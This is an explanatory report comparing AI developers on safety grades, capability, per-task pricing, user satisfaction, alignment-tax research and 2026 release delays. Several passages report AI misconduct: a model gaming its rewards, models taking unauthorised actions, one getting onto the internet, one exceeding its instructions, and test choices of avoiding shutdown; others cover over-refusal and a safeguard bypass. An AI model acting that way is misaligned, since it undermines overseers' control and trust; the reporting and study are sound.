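| xAI | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The squares now add up to 9, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 9) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.925. The assumption about Alibaba and xAI has little effect. The correlation stays between 0.83 and 0.95 wherever they rank below the top three, as long as Mistral is still last.

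The timing of the comparison affects the correlation more. In early November, before Fable 5.2 came out, the top three were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in that order. The squared rank differences for the six companies with exact scores summed to 6.5 instead of 0.5, and the correlation was 0.81. It rose to 0.99 within weeks because two companies released new models, while all the safety grades stayed the same.

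The correlation also depends on how capability is measured. It is 0.6 for the five companies with Arena ratings above, mainly because Google and Meta overtake Anthropic on that measure. Several of those ratings are within each other's margin of error, so the figure is rough, but no version of the calculation suggests that the safer companies are behind.

### Why the two rankings agree

If the six companies' capability ranks were random, the chance of a match as close as November's would be about 1 in 360, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the match doesn't show that safety makes a company's models better, since other causes could easily produce the same result.

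Money is the most obvious of them. Computing power and skilled researchers improve a model, and a company that can pay for them can also pay for a safety department. The panel's grades partly depend on safety spending. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's first place in risk assessment to its broader set of tests and varied use of outside testers, and advises xAI to build a substantial safety team. A small developer could be just as conscientious but unable to afford such testing or a substantial safety team.

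Wealth may be close to necessary for a good grade, but it isn't sufficient. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and got a D+. xAI got a failing grade while buying computing power on a scale that few can match. Managers at both companies could have spent more on safety and did not.

Greater capability could also lead to higher safety grades. A developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon has more reason to test for that than one whose model can't. Good models bring in revenue, which pays for more safety staff. They also attract scrutiny from governments and journalists, and a company may respond by publishing more about its precautions.

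Safety work may also improve the product. A model that follows instructions and doesn't guess when it lacks an answer is both safer and more useful, and the Intelligence Index rewards this slightly. One test, with 5% of the weight, gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule, and another 5% depends on how rarely the model guesses. But these tests concern product safety, so they don't suggest that a company gains capability by refusing weapons work or testing for pathogens.

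The Future of Life Institute picked the nine companies mainly by their standing on Arena, so all of them had already built fairly competitive models. A developer so cautious that it fell far behind would probably have been left out. The correlation can help a buyer choose among the companies now on offer, but it is poor evidence of how much capability a company loses by being cautious.

With only nine companies, statistical controls won't separate these explanations. A researcher who adjusted for revenue, staff and computing power would soon have almost as many variables as companies.

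### Safetywashing

A related problem is that a high score on a safety benchmark may show that a model is more capable rather than safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety without having done any safety work, which they call safetywashing.

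The finding did not apply to every benchmark. More capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge, for instance, because they knew more that could help an attacker. The paper recommended that researchers check whether scores on new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and prefer benchmarks that measure something separate from it.

In a more recent test, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis, but its hallucination rate was 59%. That rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which a capability ranking would not show a buyer.

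Safetywashing probably explains little of the agreement between the AI Safety Index and the Intelligence Index. Safety benchmarks count in only one of the safety index's six domains. The other five mostly assess company practices, which do not improve automatically when a model gets bigger. The money explanation applies fully to those five.

### The price of one job

Providers charge less for input tokens, which the customer sends, than for output tokens, which the model writes. At the end of November, ITHome listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a firm uses it to summarise a large archive of contracts, with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. The job would cost (3 × $8) + (1 × $40) = $64.

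| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $64.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $64.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 | $10 | $16.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | $1.05 |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their best models. Google charges a quarter as much, and DeepSeek charges less than a sixtieth. A customer staying with Anthropic can halve the bill to $32 by using Claude Opus 5.5, which scores one point below Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index. Meta's Muse Wonder would also cost $32, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max would cost $9.

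Discounts for repeated input can lower these totals. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for input that Astra has recently processed and stored. If 2 million of the 3 million input tokens were repeats, the Astra bill would fall from $64 to $48.80 ($8 for new input, $0.80 for repeated input and $40 for output).

### Why tokens per task can reverse the order

The calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. That is reasonable for a summary of fixed length, but not for a hard problem, where the customer also pays for the model's long reasoning. The relevant price is then the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs.

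A model with a lower token price can still cost more per task. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 60% less than GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $10 and $50. But when Artificial Analysis ran both at maximum effort, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and Astra cost $6.24. If their mix of input and output was similar, Opus must have used roughly four times as many tokens.

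Models with the same token prices can also differ widely in cost per task. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, have identical prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, but Tom's Hardware reports that Carbon cost $7.76 per task, about six times as much as Sol. Carbon did score four points higher.

The same effect shrinks DeepSeek's price advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 30 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But on the index's tasks, Opus at its lowest effort setting cost $0.98 per task and scored 35, while DeepSeek's model at maximum effort cost about $0.60 and scored 32. On difficult work, a buyer who rejects DeepSeek on ethical grounds might pay around 60% more per task and get a slightly better result. On simple work that takes both models the same number of tokens, Opus would still cost about 30 times as much.

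Anthropic's models cost more than similarly scoring OpenAI models in June, July and October. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task, about 1.8 times the $0.99 for a GPT-5.5 model that scored within a point of it, according to Artificial Analysis. In July, Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75, about 2.6 times the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also within a point. In the October comparison, Opus 5.5 cost about 1.6 times as much as GPT-6 Astra, and the two models were one point apart.

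November's releases probably widened the gap. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 for roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of Astra's cost. OpenAI's models now have the highest score at most levels of spending, and only Anthropic and Meta have models that beat them at any level.

OpenAI's own figures are even more favorable to it. The company says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra one step lower. Fable's score also covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, because another model took over on the rest. Mowshowitz thinks there was no good reason to run Fable at maximum. A firm would do better to try both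 models on a sample of its own work, at the settings it plans to use, and compare the bills.

Claude costs more mostly because of how many tokens Anthropic's models use and what the company charges for them. Anthropic could change either without becoming more or less careful, so the extra cost is not directly a payment for ethics. But a buyer who prefers Anthropic on ethical grounds still has to pay it.

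### Subscriptions, limits and features

These differences affect individuals less, because they mostly pay by the month. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as available for $20 a month. Anthropic and Google also charged about $20 for their standard plans in 2025, so choosing between the three has had little effect on a typical subscriber's bill. ChatGPT's $8 plan suits people who want to pay something but don't need the best model.

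How much work a $20 subscription buys depends on its usage limit. At list prices, $20 would buy half a million output tokens from Astra or Fable 5.2, and the contracts job above would cost more than three months' subscription, so providers limit how much subscribers can use the expensive models. Subscribers reach the limit more slowly with a model that needs fewer tokens, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes both new models partly by saying that subscribers can get more done before they reach it. Two plans at the same price can therefore allow very different amounts of work. This matters more to heavy users of Claude than to people who ask a few questions a day.

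Features may matter more to such buyers than a few points on an index. In 2025 ChatGPT and Gemini could generate pictures and Claude could not, which gave designers a good reason to pay for one of the first two, whatever they thought of the companies. The Intelligence Index would not have shown this difference, because it mainly tests work with English text. Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, and those results are a better starting point for someone who needs a voice assistant in Swahili.

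### What users say

User surveys capture some of what benchmarks miss. YouGov polled people in Britain about AI assistants between March and July 2026. Among current and former users, Claude had a net satisfaction score of 56.2, compared with 46.5 for Gemini, 46.0 for ChatGPT and 37.2 for Microsoft's Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. xAI's Grok was near the bottom of the ten assistants.

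Claude's ten-point lead is large, but its users may be unusual. Many people use ChatGPT because it was the first chatbot they heard of, whereas most Claude users went looking for an alternative and may be easier to please. Counting former users partly corrects for this, since people who tried Claude and disliked it still affect the score. Claude had the highest score among former users, while Grok scored −4.7. TechRadar does not report how many people answered, and the number could be small for a less popular product such as Claude.

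An earlier survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), found no such lead. It collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit groups and professional networks. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek got statistically indistinguishable ratings, although DeepSeek had far less funding. The comparison used only 237 of the respondents, including 59 who used Claude and 58 who used DeepSeek, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Almost four-fifths of those who described their habits used AI daily, so the results are weak evidence about occasional users.

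The survey is more useful for judging how easily people could change provider. More than 80% of respondents already used at least two chatbots, and just over half used three or more. Someone who already uses both Claude and ChatGPT can favour one for ethical reasons with hardly any effort. Awan and colleagues also asked how much each of nine reasons had mattered in choosing each product. Claude's users stressed the quality of its answers, while Grok's users stressed its content policy. The company's ethics was not among the nine reasons, so the survey can't show how many people would have selected it.

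People in both surveys knew whose product they were rating, and their opinion of the company may have affected their ratings. Arena's voters don't know which company's model wrote an answer until they have voted. Claude does less well there, behind Google and Meta for general conversation, which could mean that some of its users like it partly because they approve of Anthropic. It could equally mean that people voting on a single exchange miss qualities they would notice after months of use. Claude leads at building web pages, a more practical test, even when voters don't know its name. At the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,822, compared with 1,769 for Google's best model and 1,764 for OpenAI's.

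A highly capable model can still be unpleasant to use. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the Intelligence Index, but Mowshowitz found that most feedback on it was negative. Users complained that it could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models nice to work with. Mowshowitz also warns that Astra is geared towards whatever an automated grader would reward, although Gray Swan recorded a very low rate of cheating for it. A benchmark for one kind of cheating may not detect the behaviour that annoys people in daily use, so a month's trial is more useful to most subscribers than a three-point difference in the index.

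## Does safety training make a model less capable?

Safety training can make a model less capable, but how much depends heavily on how developers do it. In one experiment, ten minutes of crude training on refusals cut an open model's reasoning score by about half. In other experiments, which used larger models or better methods, models lost a few points or nothing, and some improved.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards:

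alignment tax = score before − score after.

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before safety training and 76 afterwards, the alignment tax is 4 points. If the second score were 83, the tax would be −3 points, which some researchers call an alignment bonus.

Suppose a model answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly before safety training and 76 after. It may have attempted all 100 and got four more wrong, in which case it has lost some ability. Or it may have refused five questions and answered 76 of the other 95 correctly. That is still 80% of the questions it attempted, so its ability may be intact.

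### How training on refusals disturbs other skills

All of a model's skills depend on the same weights. Developers teach it to refuse harmful questions by training it on examples that pair each question with a refusal. For each batch of examples, the training software calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would make the refusals more likely, then adjusts all the weights slightly. These changes may also make the model worse at algebra, and the training won't correct that because the examples contain no algebra.

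Imagine a model with only two weights. Its refusals improve if the first weight goes up by 3 and the second goes down by 1, a change we can write as s = (3, −1). Its algebra improves if the second weight goes up by 1, or r = (0, 1). Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, show that for a small training step of size η,

loss of reasoning ≈ −η(s · r).

Here s · r = (3 × 0) + (−1 × 1) = −1, so each step makes the model somewhat worse at algebra. If refusals also required a higher second weight, s · r would be positive and the same training would improve algebra.

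Reinforcement learning from human feedback is less direct. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The main model then answers many new prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the prompts are mostly requests for drafts and advice, training won't correct a change that earns better ratings but makes the model worse at French translation.

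The raters' instructions can also have side effects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, told their raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. They suspect this instruction is partly why their model hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

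### What human feedback cost the early models

Researchers at OpenAI published the first well-known measurement of the tax in that same paper. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model trained on the judgements of about 40 contractors. The table gives scores for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After training on ratings | With original training text mixed in |
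|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Scores fell by about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation, but rose by about 10 on RTE. The remedy in the last column was to keep training the model on some of the ordinary text that GPT-3 had learned from. This removed the SQuAD loss and most of the other losses, and raters liked the model's answers just as much. OpenAI's researchers cared about these losses because large ones give people a reason to use capable but unaligned models.

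Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, so their figures show how much capability the model lost from training on ratings in general.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, using ratings for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. As the model's ratings improved, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

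Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies, such as stopping early or penalising large changes to the weights. All of them preserved some skill but worsened the ratings. Averaging the model's weights from before and after the training gave the best compromise. In an equal mixture, a weight that had changed from 2.0 to 3.0 would become 2.5, and a developer can change the proportions to favour safety or skill. Averaging also beat a remedy similar to OpenAI's on two of three benchmarks, though the ordinary text in that comparison was only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

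Later work has mostly focused on reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have also tried to prevent the damage during training instead of repairing it afterwards.

### The cost for reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The first was trained on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with brief, fixed reasoning and a flat refusal. The second was trained on 1,000 examples from the SafeChain dataset, which contain long reasoning about a harmful request before the response. They then tested both copies on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and PhD-level science questions.

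| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, no safety training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model, flat refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model, SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training the model on flat refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning scores by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. Part of that 7-point drop may be noise, because the competition test has only 30 questions and the model's fall from 40% to 30% on it amounts to three questions.

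The larger loss may be partly because the flat refusals also trained the model to think briefly. That can't fully explain it, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance of safety and skill. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write anyway. Results from DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model fit this idea. A larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, and training on them lowered the smaller model's science test score by just 1 point. But its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%.

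A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the science test after training on SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These experiments probably overstate how much capability a competent developer's model would lose. The second round of training contained only safety examples, with no mathematics or science to maintain those skills. DeepSeek reports training its R1 model for harmlessness and reasoning together in the final stage.

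Training a model to be more capable can also make it less safe. Learning to reason raised s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60% before any safety training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models on safety. A developer that rushes to improve reasoning may therefore have to do more safety training afterwards.

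### Ways to lower the tax

One possible remedy in the two-weight model is to drop the part of each change that affects algebra. The refusal training would then move the weights by (3, 0) instead of (3, −1). It would keep most of its intended effect without changing the model's ability at algebra.

Guanglong Sun and colleagues do this for real models using orthogonal gradient projection. They use small samples of general tasks to estimate which changes to the weights affect general skills, then remove those changes from each step of safety training. Compared with ordinary safety training in the same two stages, the method raised the average gain across their tests from 34.0% to 42.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The average seems to combine safety tests with general ones, so it doesn't show how much capability the method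 preserved. They also point out that conflicting changes are only one cause of lost capability. Poor data or badly judged refusals can cause it too, and their method would not fix those.

*SAVeR²* removes a change only if it would harm reasoning. Yichen Sun and colleagues also train on mathematics and programming alongside safety. They tested models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights and report better safety, fewer needless refusals and no loss of general reasoning. This is the best evidence that the remedies work on very large models, although it comes from the method's inventors.

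Including mathematics in the training makes the tax harder to measure. Suppose a model scores 60 at the start and 62 after joint training on safety and mathematics. By the usual definition there is no tax. But if mathematics alone would have raised the score to 66, adding safety training lowered the result by 4 points. *SAVeR²* uses the first comparison for the overall tax and the second for each training step. A developer that reports only the first can truthfully claim there was no tax, even if safety training reduced the model's improvement.

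Developers can also start safety training earlier, while the model is first learning from text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. The researchers then asked which of two actions an AI would take when the bad one was tempting, for example because it would avoid a shutdown. The model picked the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. On questions that the documents had not covered, the rates were 6% and 40%.

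The average score across seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last tenth of this early training, so a developer could add them without retraining a model from scratch. The improvement also persisted after ordinary safety training. With a standard prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the comparison model. Choosing well in a two-option quiz is very different from behaving well as an agent with access to real computers, but if the effect carried over, four points would be a small loss for the benefit.

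### Lost ability and withheld ability

Safety-trained models sometimes seem less capable only because they refuse to answer. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models' answers to survey questions about values in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries with those of real respondents. It focused on 29 questions about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, gay rights and religious tolerance.

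Their clearest example is OLMo-3-32B, because they could test it after each stage of its training. Over three stages, its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey.

That could be misleading if the model had simply stopped answering the questions it was bad at. To check, the researchers looked at the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers when it refused. Across the models, the answers implied by these probabilities had an accuracy of 0.718, slightly better than the 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. The researchers could also move the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by adjusting a single pattern in a model's internal activity, and suppressing that pattern made the model give its underlying answer.

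So the models mostly still had the knowledge to answer these questions, and a customer can sometimes get at it by rephrasing. For example, asking how an average Egyptian would respond worked better than telling the model to imagine being Egyptian. Rephrasing would not help if training had destroyed the skill.

The finding covers 29 questions about public opinion, and the average difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222. It also doesn't show that the mathematical ability Huang and colleagues' models lost was only hidden. One of their examples suggests a real loss. When asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with F, s1.1-32B answered correctly before safety training. After training on SafeChain, it still tried to answer but got it wrong.

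### How researchers measure over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests in a test that a model refuses, researchers first have to decide which requests are harmless. Huang and colleagues counted the swear-word question as harmful, but a translator or a student of Spanish could have a good reason to ask it.

The best-known test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench uses the same idea with about 80,000 machine-written prompts and a smaller set of especially difficult ones. In both tests, people or another AI model decide whether each reply is a refusal.

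Both sets of prompts are public, so a developer can train on them, and a low rate may not predict how its model handles other requests. Companies' own figures are also hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single, broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models.

The 26-model study offers a rough comparison on one kind of harmless request, survey questions. Models that had completed their training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the bland ones, such as how important family is. Not all of these refusals are excessive caution, since a model may decline to give a personal opinion because it is an AI. The 11.5-point gap is therefore better evidence of caution than either rate. The gap was largest, at 37.6 points, for ALLaM, a model built for Arabic speakers, and close to zero for OpenAI's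 GPT-5, which also gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has replaced it several times, so its result doesn't establish how often GPT-6.2 Astra refuses. One more stage of training can double a model's refusal rate, as it did with OLMo. A hospital or a crime novelist would learn more from trying 50 of their own harmless but awkward requests on each current model. If a model refuses none of them, its true refusal rate for similar requests is probably below 6%.

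### The case that alignment makes models more useful

Before developers align it, a language model mainly continues whatever text it receives. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it responded with more ideas for stories, while its aligned version, InstructGPT, wrote the story. By this argument, an unaligned model with slightly better benchmark scores is a worse product, because customers can't easily get it to do what they want.

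Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion weights. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full-size GPT-3. Raters who had played no part in the training had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer was supposed to rely on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final stage of InstructGPT's training used less than 2% as much computing power as training GPT-3.

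But these gains came from teaching the model to follow instructions, and customers who worry about the alignment tax are usually thinking of refusals. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is a better test because Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Raters chose the more helpful of two answers to ordinary requests, and other raters tried to get harmful answers out of the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery.

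Small models lost a lot of capability after safety training. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better than before on questions without worked examples and equally well on questions that included them. Models that already specialised in programming also got better at it. Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment caused essentially no loss of capability in large models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also published the small models' losses, which is some reason to trust the conclusion.

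Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at judging the other, because a refusal is often the most harmless answer and the least helpful one. Larger models handled a mixture of the two better. Bai and colleagues describe the models they trained on both as very helpful and much less harmful than those they trained on helpfulness alone. This comparison is the relevant one for a buyer because any company that sells a chatbot will train it to be helpful, whatever the company thinks about safety.

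### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, and Bai and colleagues warned that conclusions from small models might not hold for large ones. The same group had earlier seen a similar pattern in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small models significantly worse at some tests and larger ones noticeably better. Larger models forget less when they learn something new, which would explain both results.

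But size can't be the whole explanation. InstructGPT was more than three times as large as the biggest model Bai and colleagues trained, yet it lost 18 points on SQuAD until OpenAI changed the training method. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference, because Bai and colleagues' seven main tests included neither translation nor SQuAD. Larger models also don't seem less prone to needless refusals. Zahraei and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's size and its extra refusals on sensitive questions, and they attribute the differences to how each developer trained its models.

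Big commercial developers can afford to mix safety examples with mathematics and programming, test for lost capability, and repeat a training stage that goes badly. They also attempt much more than the experimenters did, such as making models resist attackers who keep trying for hours. Some add separate filters for requests about cyberattacks or biology, which restrict customers without changing the model's weights. Safety training probably lowers frontier models' scores on ordinary work by a few points at most. This is an informed guess, because outsiders can't compare a model before and after safety training when the company releases only the finished version.

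Buyers can compare products without knowing how much capability safety training removes, because a finished model's benchmark scores already reflect any loss. The size of the loss matters more to the developer, which could raise its model's scores by doing less safety training if the loss is large.

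## How far do delayed and restricted releases set a developer back?

The delays of 2026 kept models from customers for a few weeks to a few months. The best models gain 14 or 15 points a year on one index, so these delays amount to roughly one to four points. No leading developer fell far behind because of them. An older delay, which let ChatGPT reach the public before Claude, may have set Anthropic back more.

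| Start | What the developer held back | From whom | For how long | Stated reason | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | First version of Claude | The public | About a year | Safety research | ChatGPT |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 | The public | About seven months | Testing and safety training | Meta's LLaMA |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | All but 50 or so organisations | Nine weeks, until Claude Fable 5 | Skill at cyberattacks | Meta's Muse Spark |
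| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers | Less than 12 weeks | US government order | Probably GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 2026 | Some of OpenAI's training | Nobody directly | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Models' unauthorised actions | Claude Opus 5 |
| Summer 2026 | Some of Anthropic's training | Nobody directly | Several weeks | Models' unauthorised actions | Grok 4.6 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | All but a few testers at first | Some limits remained in November | Skill at cyberattacks | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon |
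| 20 September 2026 | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Nobody directly | 11 days | A model got onto the internet | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Everyone | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Exceeded its instructions in tests | Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Claude didn't reach the public until March 2023. Nobody can say how many customers Anthropic lost because of the delay, since it might not have attracted as much attention as OpenAI did if it had released first.

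Delaying GPT-4 hurt OpenAI much less. The company finished the main training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, and no rival released anything as good in between. Today a developer that waited seven months would probably be 8 or 9 points behind.

### Nine weeks without Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. In April Anthropic gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that was 27 years old.

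Other customers waited until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. LatestLY's *US Government Orders Anthropic To Suspend Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a model of the same class with added filters that send risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A biologist who paid for Fable 5 could therefore get answers from Opus 4.8 to some questions.

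From 7 April to 9 June is 63 days, a release lag of nine weeks. To turn that into capability we can use the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research institute, which combines many benchmarks on a different scale from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the best models' gains at about 15 points a year, and its estimate from September 2026 is 14. So

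points lost = weeks of delay × (14 to 15) ÷ 52,

or roughly one point for every four weeks. Nine weeks comes to between 2.4 and 2.6 points.

The lag could have been longer, because Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, according to the model's system card. Customers waited 15 weeks from that date, or 4.0 to 4.3 points, though the early version may not have been fit to sell.

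The formula also assumes steady progress, but the frontier moves in jumps. A developer loses no ground if its rivals release nothing better during the delay, but it loses several points if one of them releases a better model the next day. Anthropic had some room to wait. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests in April. Even in June, Opus 4.8 scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index.

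Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview throughout, so keeping it from customers probably did little to slow work on the next model. The company mainly gave up sales and whatever it would have learned from more users.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic shut it off for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version without the cyber safeguards. The US government, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to stop access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Davison's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it had to cut off all of them.

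The government gave Anthropic no details of its concern. The company believed that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration of the technique, which revealed a few minor flaws that were already public and that other models could also find. It objected that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* connects the order with the company's other disputes with the Trump administration, but offers no evidence that they caused it.

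By 31 August Anthropic was again writing about customers who used Fable 5, so the suspension lasted less than 12 weeks. It was probably a good deal shorter, because in July Artificial Analysis was comparing Fable 5's running costs with a rival's. The suspension doesn't count as release lag, since the developer's caution didn't cause it. But a firm that lost the model halfway through a project had the same problem whatever the cause.

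### What a training pause costs

A training pause can set a developer back further than a withheld release, because the developer, like its customers, has to wait for the better model. After a security incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and tests continued. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

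In September a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed after 11 days, on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company now trains these models with no internet access.

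The two pauses lasted 25 days. If each day of pause delayed the next model by a day, the pauses set OpenAI back about one point. The true figure could be lower because other work continued, or higher because the largest run was delayed longer.

The new precautions also have a continuing cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $10 million of model use during training would cost another $2 million.

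In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Three days are worth about a tenth of a point. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of them. After its own incidents came to light in the summer, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

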